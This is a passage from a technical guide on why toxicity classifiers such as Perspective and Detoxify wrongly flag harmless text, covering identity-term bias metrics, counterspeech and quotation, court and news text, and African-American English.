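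- Subgroup AUC is the probability that a random toxic text about the group scores above a random harmless text about the same group.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") is the probability that a random toxic text from the background scores above a random harmless text about the group.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") is the probability that a random toxic text about the group scores above a random harmless text from the background.

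BPSN AUC reveals false positives because it falls when harmless texts about a group score as high as toxic texts that don't mention it. A low BNSP AUC points to missed abuse against the group, and a low subgroup AUC means that the classifier doesn't reliably separate harmless from toxic texts about the group.

The following ten scores are invented.

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |
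| Subgroup | 0.65, 0.85 | 0.92, 0.97 |

Within the subgroup, both toxic texts score above both harmless ones, so subgroup AUC is 4/4, or 1. BNSP AUC is 6/6, also 1. For BPSN AUC, the harmless text at 0.65 scores below two of the three toxic background texts, and the harmless text at 0.85 scores below only one of them. BPSN AUC is therefore 3/6, or 0.5, which is chance level.

Two of the three measures are therefore perfect, even though no single threshold works for this classifier. A threshold of 0.5 flags both harmless texts about the group. A threshold of 0.91 flags neither, but it misses all the toxic background texts. The ordinary AUC for all ten texts is 0.88, which doesn't show where the problem lies.

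These measures replaced pinned AUC, an earlier measure by the same team that computed a single AUC on a group's texts mixed with a sample of all texts. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that pinned AUC could hide bias. Deleting half of the harmless sentences with "gay" from the test set raised the pinned AUC for that word from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier was the same.

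Borkan and colleagues applied the new measures to two versions of Perspective, the original and one that Jigsaw had retrained with added harmless examples. The retrained version had a much higher BPSN AUC on the template sentences.

| Term | Original version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The original version was more likely than not to score a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence from the background. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC were already at least 0.98 for all three terms, so a developer who checked only those metrics would have missed the problem.

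The improvement was narrower on real comments. It appeared in short comments, where Jigsaw had added the most examples, but was much smaller across the full set. Scores for comments about black and Asian people didn't improve even among short ones, because Jigsaw had added no examples for those groups.

Some bias also remained after retraining, in a form that AUC can miss. A harmless template sentence with "gay" still scored above a harmless background sentence about 97% of the time, compared with 98% before. The scores had fallen below those of most real abuse, but not to the level of other harmless text. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a similar gap in Perspective, which gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a score of 32% and the same sentence with "French man" 3%. Neither would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5, but a rude word or an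 awkward phrase could push the first over it much more easily.

Later versions of Perspective seem to have reduced the problem further. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that about 10,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts moved from toxic to non-toxic after rescoring, while only around 200 moved the other way. Words such as "black" and "white" were prominent in the prompts that became non-toxic.

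### What the "unbiased" Detoxify model fixed

Jigsaw's 2019 competition ranked entries by a score that combined the ordinary AUC with the three bias measures:

score = ¼ × AUC + ¼ × M(subgroup AUCs) + ¼ × M(BPSN AUCs) + ¼ × M(BNSP AUCs)

Here M is an average over nine identities, calculated so that the weakest result counts most:

M(x₁, …, x₉) = ((x₁⁻⁵ + … + x₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5)

If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.60, the ordinary mean is 0.91, but M is 0.83. Competitors therefore gained more by raising the lowest group's AUC than by raising the others.

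Detoxify's unbiased model is Unitary's model for this competition. Unitary trained it on the far larger Civil Comments collection to predict both toxicity and the identities a comment mentions.

The identity outputs may help because the model computes all its outputs from one summary of the text. To get both the identity and toxicity outputs right, the model has to represent "mentions Muslims" and "is abusive" separately. But it can still use the first as evidence for the second.

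Civil Comments has the same imbalance, too. Borkan and colleagues report the share of toxic comments by the identity that raters saw mentioned.

| Comments that mention | Share toxic |
|---|---|
| Any subject (all comments) | 8.0% |
| Women | 13.7% |
| Men | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 22.8% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 28.4% |

The mention of a group is therefore still a useful clue to toxicity in this data. But the larger collection has many more harmless comments about each group. Of the 10,997 comments about gay or lesbian people, almost 7,900 were not toxic, which gives the model much more to learn from than the few thousand passages in Jigsaw's earlier experiment.

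It is hard to say how much this helped, because Unitary's model card gives no such combined score for toxic-bert. A combined score can also be high when the classifier does badly on one group. In the example above, if every other AUC were 0.95, the total would still be 0.92, but harmless texts about the ninth group would score higher than toxic background texts 40% of the time.

The nine identities are men, women, gay or lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, black people, white people, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness. Deaf people and transgender people are not on the list. "I am a woman who is deaf" would count only as a comment about women, so the combined score doesn't show whether the word "deaf" still causes false positives. "Unbiased" describes the aim of the competition, not a test result.

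### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested whether commercial content moderation services had solved the problem. (This audit is separate from the 2026 survey of Perspective by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues.) Between March and August 2024, they sent over five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. In each of their four datasets, half the texts were toxic or hateful, both overall and within each group. This balance let them use pinned AUC without the distortion described above.

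The false positive rates varied enormously.

| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

ToxiGen includes machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs, and SBIC contains real posts with implied stereotypes. HateXplain contains short, explicit posts. Every service wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless texts in HateXplain.

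The worst result came from Google's service on ToxiGen. It flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, only 200 of which were toxic. Even if it caught all the toxic texts, it also flagged 185 of the 200 harmless ones, so its false positive rate was at least 92.5%. Its pinned AUC for this group was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

#### Swapping one identity for another

Texts about one group may be harder to judge than texts about another. To rule out this explanation, the researchers changed only the identity term and compared the two scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) introduced this measure and reported that toxicity classifiers labeled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

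Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "Muslim" with "Christian". They applied these pairs to the Jigsaw templates to get 25,738 pairs of sentences, and to HateXplain to get another 9,190. For each pair they calculated

difference = score with the dominant term − score with the marginalised term

so a negative result means that the marginalised term raised the score. In one example, the services gave "Being Muslim is fun" an average of 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36, a difference of −0.06.

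LGBTQIA+ terms raised scores in every service, and "gay" had by far the largest effect, with a mean difference of −0.24. Terms for women and black people had small effects. Most services scored Latino terms lower than the corresponding phrases with "white". There was too little data on disability terms to support a conclusion, because the templates contained none of them and HateXplain supplied only 31 pairs.

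Swapping identity terms mattered more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, which is what a sigmoid would produce. If a word adds 2 to the sum behind a score, it raises a harmless sentence from 0.12 to 0.50, but an already abusive one only from 0.982 to 0.998. An identity term therefore distorts the score most when the text gives the classifier little other evidence.

#### Finding the words behind the errors

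The researchers also looked for the words responsible by running SHAP only on texts that the services had misclassified. SHAP hides different combinations of words and estimates how much each word contributes to the score. Among OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, the five strongest contributors were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google, 26 of the top 50 contributors were identity terms.

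Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and sorted them by cause. A neutral mention of a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's, 15% of OpenAI's and only 6% of Perspective's. So identity terms alone explain a minority of the false positives. Others involved descriptions of hateful events, replies to hate, reclaimed slurs and dialect. In 2% to 13% of cases, depending on the service, the two readers thought the text was hateful and the dataset's label was wrong.

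#### Which services did better

Amazon and OpenAI performed most consistently across the four datasets, but neither was best on all of them. OpenAI showed the least bias in the swaps, while Amazon showed the most, against Muslims and Jews. Perspective had the lowest false positive rates on ToxiGen and Civil Comments. Its rate on ToxiGen was low partly because it flagged very little, and it missed 75% of the toxic texts. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published Civil Comments, which may have helped Perspective on that dataset. Still, neutral mentions of groups caused only a small share of Perspective's errors, which suggests that Jigsaw's years of work on the problem had some effect.

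Google's result is puzzling, because swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" didn't change its scores much. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused its errors. Another possible explanation is that Google's service scores categories such as "Religion & belief" and "Health", and the researchers took the highest score among the categories they considered relevant. If they included those two, any text about Jewish or disabled people might score high for its topic alone, and swapping one religion for another would make no difference. The service did worst on these two groups. A developer who uses the highest score among several labels should check that each label measures abuse.

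### How the remedies compare

Balancing the training data is the fix with the best evidence, which comes from Jigsaw's control experiment. But someone has to think of each term in advance, and the Perspective results suggest that groups left off the list see no improvement. A developer can get a similar effect without new text by giving harmless comments about a group more weight in training. Jiang and Vosoughi report that Jigsaw recommended this in its own training material and described the bias as eliminated. When Jiang and Vosoughi queried Perspective in 2020, they found clear improvement on the original sentences but still found false positives on others.

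A cruder method, which Garg and colleagues call blindness, replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so "Some people are gay" and "some people are straight" always get the same score. But this also removes information the classifier may need, since some insults are offensive only because of the group they target.

Attention regularisation needs no word list. In a model like BERT, attention weights determine how much each token draws on every other token. The method adds a penalty during training when these weights concentrate on a few tokens:

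loss = classification error − α × (average entropy of the attention weights)

Entropy is high when attention is spread out, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the model to use the rest of the sentence as well as "gay". This could help with terms nobody thought to list. However, it supplies no new examples, so if nearly all the short training comments with a word are abusive, the model may learn little from the rest of the sentence. The penalty also applies to real insults, where concentrating on one word is often right.

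Separate identity labels are most useful for measurement. Jigsaw needed them to calculate BPSN AUC on real comments, which refer to groups in ways that a word list misses, such as "same-sex marriage". They are expensive, though, and Jigsaw collected them for only 450,000 of its 1.8 million comments. Their benefit as extra training outputs is harder to establish, because the unbiased model also differed from toxic-bert in its training comments, labels and base model.

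Developers can combine these methods, and balanced data is the sensible place to start. Whichever they choose, they should test the classifier on terms that were not used in the fix.

### Why equal error rates may need different thresholds

In the invented example with ten scores, no single threshold classified every text correctly, but a threshold of 0.5 for background texts and 0.9 for texts about the group would.

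More generally, suppose that naming a group adds δ to the log-odds of a text's toxicity score. To give texts that name the group the same false positive rate as other texts, the filter has to add δ to the log-odds of its threshold for those texts. With δ = 2, a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.88. If harmless and toxic texts shift equally, this also equalises recall.

In practice, naming a group can shift the scores of harmless and toxic texts by different amounts. In the retrained version of Perspective, harmless template sentences with "gay" scored higher than other harmless ones about 97% of the time, while toxic sentences with "gay" scored higher than other toxic ones about 85% of the time. When this happens, a threshold that equalises false positives will usually leave recall unequal, and a developer has to decide which matters more. The choice is uncomfortable because a higher threshold for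 texts about gay people means that abuse of gay people must score higher before the filter stops it.

Equal error rates wouldn't make the flags equally reliable either. If a classifier had 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate for every group, 58% of its flags would be correct at the 8% toxicity rate for all Civil Comments, and 86% at the 28.4% rate for comments about gay or lesbian people.

Separate thresholds also need more data. A developer needs roughly 1,100 harmless texts for each group to estimate a false positive rate of about 3% to within one percentage point. The filter must also recognise which group a text mentions, which the unbiased model is trained to do for only nine identities.

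How much this bias matters depends on what happens to a flagged text. Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use. If a website deletes every comment above the threshold, inflated scores for "gay" make it harder to discuss gay people there. If moderators read all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same bias gets harmless comments about gay people published sooner. An output filter that blocks answers automatically works like the website that deletes comments, so a user who asks about gay history may get no answer.

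## Why is text flagged when it quotes or condemns abuse?

Someone who writes "Immigrants are scum" uses an insult, while someone who writes "Calling immigrants scum is cruel" mentions the same insult to reject it. Philosophers distinguish between use, which is saying something with words, and mention, which is quoting or discussing the words themselves.

The sentence about cruelty is counterspeech, which answers or condemns hateful or false statements, often by repeating them. Flagging it is more understandable than flagging "I am a gay black woman", because counterspeech often contains a real insult, and only the surrounding words show that the writer disagrees with it.

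### Why the surrounding words often don't help

toxic-bert receives both sentences about immigrants as rows of tokens, and "immigrants" and "scum" stand close together in both. To give the condemnation a low score, the model must have learned that "calling" and "is cruel" change what the insult is doing there. As with identity terms, it can learn this only from training examples that show the difference.

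Those examples are scarce. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out that people mention words less often than they use them. They also cite an earlier analysis that listed mentions as a distinct kind of false positive in toxic comment classifiers. One example was a comment whose writer said they had deleted someone else's remark that a group was "dumb".

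The training labels may also be a cause. A typical annotation question asks whether a text contains rude or hateful language, and a text that quotes an insult does. Raters who answer literally will label the quotation as toxic, and a model trained on their answers will flag similar text. The problem with identity terms is different because it can arise even when every label is right.

Quotation marks are an unreliable sign that text is quoting abuse, because people often leave them out in informal writing. And if a filter excused everything inside quotation marks, a hostile user could get insults past it by asking the chatbot to put them in quotation marks.

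In tests by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, wrongly called 29% of counterspeech replies with quotation marks hateful, compared with 7% of those without. This is probably because people quote word for word when the language is especially severe, to distance themselves from it. But the percentages fit 2 replies out of 7 and 6 out of 83, so the evidence is weak. Replies to misinformation showed the same pattern, with error rates of 25% with quotation marks and 10% without.

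### HateCheck: short sentences that isolate the error

In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a set of tests to find out which kinds of sentence hate speech classifiers get wrong. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees had seen moderation systems penalise people for quoting abuse in order to call it out.

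The result was 29 functional tests, each covering one kind of sentence, with 3,728 short cases in total. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, such as "I hate immigrants", and eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants". The researchers wrote templates and filled them with the names of seven groups. Five annotators checked every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and all others made from the same template.

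They tested four systems around the start of 2021. Two were BERT models, one trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and the other on tweets collected by Founta and colleagues. The other two were commercial systems, Perspective (using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5) and SiftNinja (from the moderation company Two Hat). The table shows the percentage of cases each system classified correctly.

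| Kind of sentence | Example | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns hate and quotes it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Condemns hate without a direct quotation | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Negates a hateful statement | "No [group] deserves to die." | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
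| Names a group neutrally | "I live with two [group]." | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| All hateful cases | | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

Perspective flagged about 84% of the condemnations that quoted hate, almost as high as its rate for hateful sentences, and 96% of the negated statements, which was above that rate. A sentence such as "No Muslim deserves to die" differs from a hateful one by a single short word, which evidently had little influence on the score.

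Each system had similar results for the two kinds of condemnation, although only one kind contains a quotation. The sentences also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quotation marks, but it suggests that adding them would prevent few false flags.

Perspective did far better on neutral statements about groups, getting 84% correct. Jigsaw had spent years adding harmless sentences of that kind to the training data, but the improvement on identity terms evidently did not carry over to quoted abuse. A developer who tests a filter only on sentences like "I am a gay man" may therefore miss this error.

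SiftNinja scored highest, at 79.8%, because it labeled nearly everything harmless. A program that never flagged anything would score 100% on every harmless test. SiftNinja caught only 9% of the hateful cases, yet it flagged about 20% of the condemnations that quoted hate.

#### Can a BERT model learn the difference?

The swearing tests suggest that a classifier can learn when a swear word is harmless and when it is part of an attack. Both BERT models correctly classified at least 99% of the harmless sentences with swearing and caught 83% and 73% of the hateful ones. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models would probably benefit from more training examples of counterspeech and negated hate.

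In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) repeatedly trained BERT on all but one of HateCheck's functional tests and measured its accuracy on the one left out. Accuracy improved, so training a model on condemnations that don't quote abuse may help it classify those that do. But when they left out a whole family of related tests, such as all the counterspeech, training on the other families brought no improvement.

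The extra training also made the models significantly worse on ordinary tweets. For one hateful tweet containing a slur, a model's predicted probability of hate fell from 98% to 0.2%. A model trained on a few thousand template sentences can learn to recognise those templates without learning how quoting a statement differs from making it.

HateCheck is limited evidence about toxic-bert because Röttger and colleagues didn't test that model. They also counted "You make me sick" as harmless when it isn't aimed at a protected group, whereas toxic-bert is supposed to flag personal insults. But condemning hate is harmless under either definition, and two models with the same BERT base wrongly flagged about 70% of sentences that did so. Toxic-bert was trained on similar single comments, so it probably has the same problem.

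### What happened with replies written by people

Template sentences are useful for finding an error but are a poor guide to how often it occurs in real writing. Gligorić and colleagues used longer replies from datasets that pair a hateful or false statement with a response to it. Human experts wrote the replies to hate. The misinformation was about COVID-19 vaccines, and the replies to it came from social media posts and recruited participants.

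In one pair of a hateful statement and a reply, the statement is "Jews are born greedy". The reply repeats those words, traces the charge to medieval stereotypes and rejects it. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by statement and reply averaged 3.4 words. Two annotators checked 160 statements and confirmed that the original posts used the shared words and the replies mentioned them.

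The researchers then asked several systems to separate the hateful statements from the replies.

| System | Replies wrongly flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" | 21% | 33% |
| Perspective, "toxicity" | 20% | 37% |
| RoBERTa hate speech model | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |
| Perspective, "insult" | 4% | 61% |

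ToxiGen HateBERT, a BERT model trained to recognise implied hate, flagged 24% of the replies and 22% of the hateful statements, so it was no better than guessing on this test. Perspective's "insult" score had the lowest false positive rate, largely because it flagged few texts of any kind.

Most of the false positive rates have a margin of error of about 5 to 10 percentage points because, judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only 90 replies. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo could easily be chance.

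Perspective's "identity attack" score wrongly flagged 84% of quoted condemnations in HateCheck but only 21% of the experts' replies here. One reason may be length. HateCheck sentences average about nine words, so a quoted insult makes up much of the text, while the experts' replies also explain why the statement was wrong. Some of the phrases they repeat also aren't hostile. One reply repeats only "being forced fed", from a complaint about teaching Islam in schools. Jigsaw may also have improved Perspective between the two studies. The 21% figure is a better guide to reasoned replies, and the 84% figure to short sentences that repeat an insult in full. Scoring reasoned replies sentence by sentence could therefore push their error rate towards 84%.

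#### Does confusing use with mention cause the wrong flags?

To test this, the researchers also asked the language models whether each text used the harmful words or only mentioned them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misjudged in this way, compared with 4.5% of those it had judged correctly.

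That result combines hate speech with misinformation, and most of the evidence comes from misinformation. For hate speech alone, GPT-4's rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.37). The link for hate speech was much clearer in an older version of GPT-3.5, with rates of 53% and 10%. Even there, one mistake may not cause the other, because a reply that is hard to understand could cause both.

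The remedy provides better evidence because it shows how the results change when the model is told to treat mentions differently. The researchers rewrote GPT-4's instructions to define use and mention, explain that mentioning hateful words doesn't make a text hateful, and give examples. They also told the model to reason step by step and decide whether the words were used or mentioned before giving its verdict. False positives on replies to hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. On misinformation, false positives fell from 10.2% to 4.2%.

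Part of this gain may come from the step-by-step reasoning. But the instruction alone, without examples or step-by-step reasoning, still cut false positives to 5.4% on replies to hate, so the distinction itself seems to help. The size of the gain is less certain, because the reported reductions are consistent with a drop from just 23 wrong flags to 4. The change also had a bigger downside for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then caught 27% fewer false statements about vaccines.

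toxic-bert can't benefit from this method, because it takes no instructions. A developer can use it only with a guard model or another language model that accepts a written policy.

#### Which replies suffered most

The error rate also varied with the group being discussed. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies defending Jewish people and 9% of those defending people of colour, but about 1% of those defending women or migrants. Replies about some groups are therefore at risk of being flagged for the identity term as well as the quoted abuse.

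A model that wrongly flags few replies defending a group may also miss much of the hate against it, but the two don't always go together. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged only 0.4% of replies defending migrants but missed 46% of the hateful statements about them. For disabled people, it wrongly flagged 4% of replies defending them and missed 4% of the hateful statements.

### Newer models, older classifiers

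GPT-4 is far weaker than the best language models of late 2026, so its error rates probably overstate the problem for a good current guard model. The older results for BERT models remain relevant to toxic-bert because its weights haven't changed since 2020.

Newer language models still react somewhat to surface words. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that they wrongly flag harmless online comments more often when these contain words such as "you" and "your". Among harmless forum comments and chatbot messages that also got low scores from Detoxify, three or more such words multiplied the false positive rate of Anthropic's Claude Haiku by 3.8 to 12.7, depending on the dataset. Rewriting harmless forum comments in the third person reduced the share that Haiku flagged by 3.7 to 8.1 percentage points.

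This doesn't test quotation, but the two problems can occur in the same sentence. Counterspeech often addresses the abuser directly, combining a repeated insult with "you", as in "You have to stop calling them disgusting".

### Texts that have to quote

Counterspeech can sometimes avoid repeating an insult. But courts usually have to quote the offensive words when deciding whether a supervisor's remark was racist, as do witnesses describing harassment and journalists reporting what a politician said.

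#### Court opinions

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) collected about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text for *Pile of Law* and ran four toxicity classifiers on US Supreme Court opinions. In modern legal writing, lawyers and judges quote offensive words more often than they use them directly, because professional rules forbid them to insult people but discrimination cases depend on who said what.

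One test sentence came from *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 decision that struck down bans on interracial marriage. In it, the court quoted the law it was about to overturn, under which any white person who married a "colored person" could be sent to prison. Detoxify scored the quotation 0.60. It scored a sentence from *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to the descendants of enslaved Africans, 0.26. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore block the *Loving* quotation but pass the *Dred Scott* sentence. The researchers suggest that the archaic wording of *Dred Scott* may explain its low score.

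The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in civil rights opinions. The share of sentences that the classifiers rated as toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the court was dismantling official segregation. Many of those opinions probably quoted or described racist laws before striking them down.

Whether such a flag is a mistake depends partly on the definition of toxicity. A judge who quotes a supervisor's profanity has written something toxic if any profanity counts, but not if toxicity requires an intention to insult. toxic-bert's labels don't settle the question, since someone could reasonably label the quotation "obscene" but not an "insult" by the judge. Before counting the filter's errors, a developer therefore has to decide whether users may see such words in quotations.

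#### Why adding context is a poor cure

Scoring a quotation together with the text around it should reduce wrong flags. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that the ToxiGen classifier rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and two after each. The scores dropped by 55 to 57 percentage points on average. The score for a passage in *Loving* that quotes another part of the marriage law fell from 0.82 to 0.40.

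But the sample also included direct insults, and their scores dropped too. A speaker's description of expert witnesses as the worst kind of liar scored 0.91 alone and 0.00 with the surrounding text. A judge's own statement that the Chinese were "a race so different from our own" fell from 0.78 to 0.03. The context lowered the scores only by adding neutral words that offset the hostile ones, without making the statements harmless.

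Part of the drop may also come from how the researchers chose the sentences. They picked the highest-scoring ones from a very large set, so almost any change to the text would have lowered the scores on average. The result still shows that a low score for a longer passage doesn't prove that the classifier recognized that the abuse was quoted.

This complicates the choice between scoring whole answers and single sentences. Scoring whole answers would probably reduce the flags on quotations, but it would also let more real abuse through. Even then, a long passage of quoted testimony could fill toxic-bert's 512-token limit and leave no room for the sentence that identifies the speaker.

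#### News

News articles contain quotations and report violence in words that resemble threats. Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022) encountered both problems when they built *StreamingQA*, a set of questions and answers from English news articles published between 2007 and 2020. They wanted to remove toxic questions with Perspective, but it gave high toxicity scores to harmless ones containing words such as "shoot", "death" and "abuse". Other triggers were the country name Niger, balls in sport and surnames that sound like insults.

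They therefore chose thresholds by reading the questions. For each of six specific labels, such as "threat" and "insult", they divided the scores into bands 0.05 wide. Two annotators judged 50 questions per band, starting with the highest scores. The team removed bands from the top down until it reached two neighbouring bands that each contained less than 30% toxic questions. It removed the upper band of that pair and kept the lower one.

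The resulting thresholds ranged from 0.55 for severe toxicity to 0.90 for threats. The high threshold for threats makes sense for news, where many sentences describe killings but contain no threat. The researchers also adjusted the definitions so that a report of violence counted as a threat only if it was unnecessarily graphic.

The procedure removed 0.57% of the questions, so filtering news needn't destroy much of it. But the team estimated that 0.5% of the remaining questions were toxic, a rough figure because it amounts to five questions in a sample of 1,000. Even if every removed question had been toxic, the filter would have caught only about half of the toxic ones (0.57 / 1.07 ≈ 53%). The procedure also required people to judge more than 5,500 examples, and it dealt with short questions about the news. Articles or summaries that quote abuse at length would probably be harder to filter.

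### Evidence that quotation matters less than it seems

Some counterspeech is impolite. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied replies to new members of 104 hate forums on Reddit. On average, Perspective gave counterspeech a toxicity score 88% higher than replies in those forums that were neither counterspeech nor hate speech. It scored hate speech higher still.

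Earlier research had shown that classifiers mistake mentioning abusive language for using it, so Hickey and colleagues tested whether this explained the high scores. When they removed quoted text from the counterspeech, replaced common slurs with neutral terms and scored it again, the average hardly changed. Most of the measured toxicity therefore came from something other than marked quotations and common slurs, presumably often the repliers' own hostility. More toxic counterspeech was also more likely to be followed by toxic replies, so flagging it may be justified.

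Quoting abuse may still affect a classifier's scores despite this result. The test removed only quoted text and common slurs, so a reply that paraphrased an insult without either would have kept its score. A language model had identified the counterspeech, and a manual check found that about a fifth of its choices were wrong, some of which may have been hostile comments of another kind. The result is also an average. If 5% of replies quote abuse and removing the quotation lowers each of their scores by 0.4, the overall average falls by only 0.02, even though the quotation may decide whether the filter flags those replies.

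### A rare error that can dominate some applications

The Reddit result and HateCheck are compatible because they measure different things. HateCheck measures how often a classifier fails when a text condemns hate. The Reddit average also depends on how many texts contain quotations in the first place. For an output filter, the number of wrong flags from this cause is

wrong flags = number of answers × share that harmlessly quote or condemn abuse × false positive rate on such answers

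The next table applies this to 10,000 answers from three imaginary applications, using invented shares. The low case uses Perspective's false positive rate of 20% on experts' replies, and the high case uses its rate of 84% on HateCheck's short quoted condemnations.

| Application | Share that quotes or condemns abuse | Wrong flags at 20% | Wrong flags at 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and travel assistant | 0.1% | 2 | 8 |
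| News summariser | 5% | 100 | 420 |
| Assistant for harassment complaints | 50% | 1,000 | 4,200 |

The developer of the travel assistant could reasonably ignore the problem. At the high rate, though, the same filter would make the complaints assistant almost useless and would fail the users who need to describe what someone said to them. Commercial moderation services can cause the same problem. Earlier studies found that Perspective over-moderates counterspeech.

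The developer of such an application needs a separate test set of harmless answers that quote or condemn abuse, because an overall false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often the filter will wrongly flag them. A language model can help make this set with little effort. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, took 20 sensitive phrases from a dataset of offensive posts and had GPT-4o write empowering or educational statements around them. One statement called ISIS a terrorist organisation and urged people to learn about its dangers. For a summariser, the test set should also include faithful summaries of abusive sources, in which the quotation is part of what the user asked for.

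## What other harmless language is flagged?

Unitary reports that Detoxify gives "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.70%, although the sentence insults nobody. Without "stupid", the score is 0.05%. Adding the word raises the log-odds by 13.4, compared with 1.7 for adding "gay" to "I am a man" on Perspective in 2017.

### Strong words without a target

Unitary warns that any comment containing words associated with swearing, insults or hate speech is likely to score high, even if the author is joking or being self-deprecating. The warning covers the unbiased model too.

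As with identity terms, the cause is probably that "stupid" mostly appears in attacks in the training comments. Detoxify does respond to more than rude words, since it scores "Women are not as smart as men" at 91.41%.

Not every strong word causes this error. The BERT models in the HateCheck tests passed almost all harmless swearing. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, suggest that people swear for emphasis so often that models see plenty of harmless examples. (All three work for or advise a company that sells moderation software.)

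A chatbot with a casual style is the most likely to be wrongly flagged. If it tells a frustrated programmer, "That's a stupid bug, but one line fixes it", a filter that scores single sentences may block the whole answer because of the word "stupid". A developer can look for words that trigger the filter by deleting them one at a time from harmless answers and rescoring each version.

### African-American English

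African-American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, common among Black Americans but not limited to them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. Speakers of the dialect understand the first sentence as harmless.

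To find out where such scores come from, Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on the Davidson and Founta collections of tweets, which crowd-workers had rated. They used a statistical model to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. The two BERT models in the HateCheck tests were trained on the same collections. The table shows how often Sap's classifiers put a tweet in a category when the raters had not.

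| Training tweets | Wrong label | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The Davidson classifier correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African-American English and only 87.5% of the others. With so many false positives, it could be that accurate on the dialect only if the raters had labeled the great majority of those tweets offensive.

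Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-based classifiers on five collections, including these two, and ran them on tweets by people who wrote mostly in one of the two dialects. The classifier trained on the Davidson collection labeled 17.3% of the tweets by users of African-American English offensive, compared with 6.5% of the other group's tweets. Nearly all the other comparisons also showed a higher rate for users of African-American English.

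Nobody had rated those tweets for abuse, so a higher flag rate could partly reflect a real difference in content. Davidson and colleagues therefore also compared only tweets that contained the same strong word. Among tweets with the n-word spelled with a final "a", most gaps shrank and some reversed. For example, the Davidson classifier labeled 58% of those in African-American English as hate speech, compared with 65% of the others. But vocabulary apparently doesn't explain the whole disparity, because among tweets with the word "bitch", the Founta classifier still applied the hate label 2.7 times as often to those in African-American English.

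#### What the raters contributed

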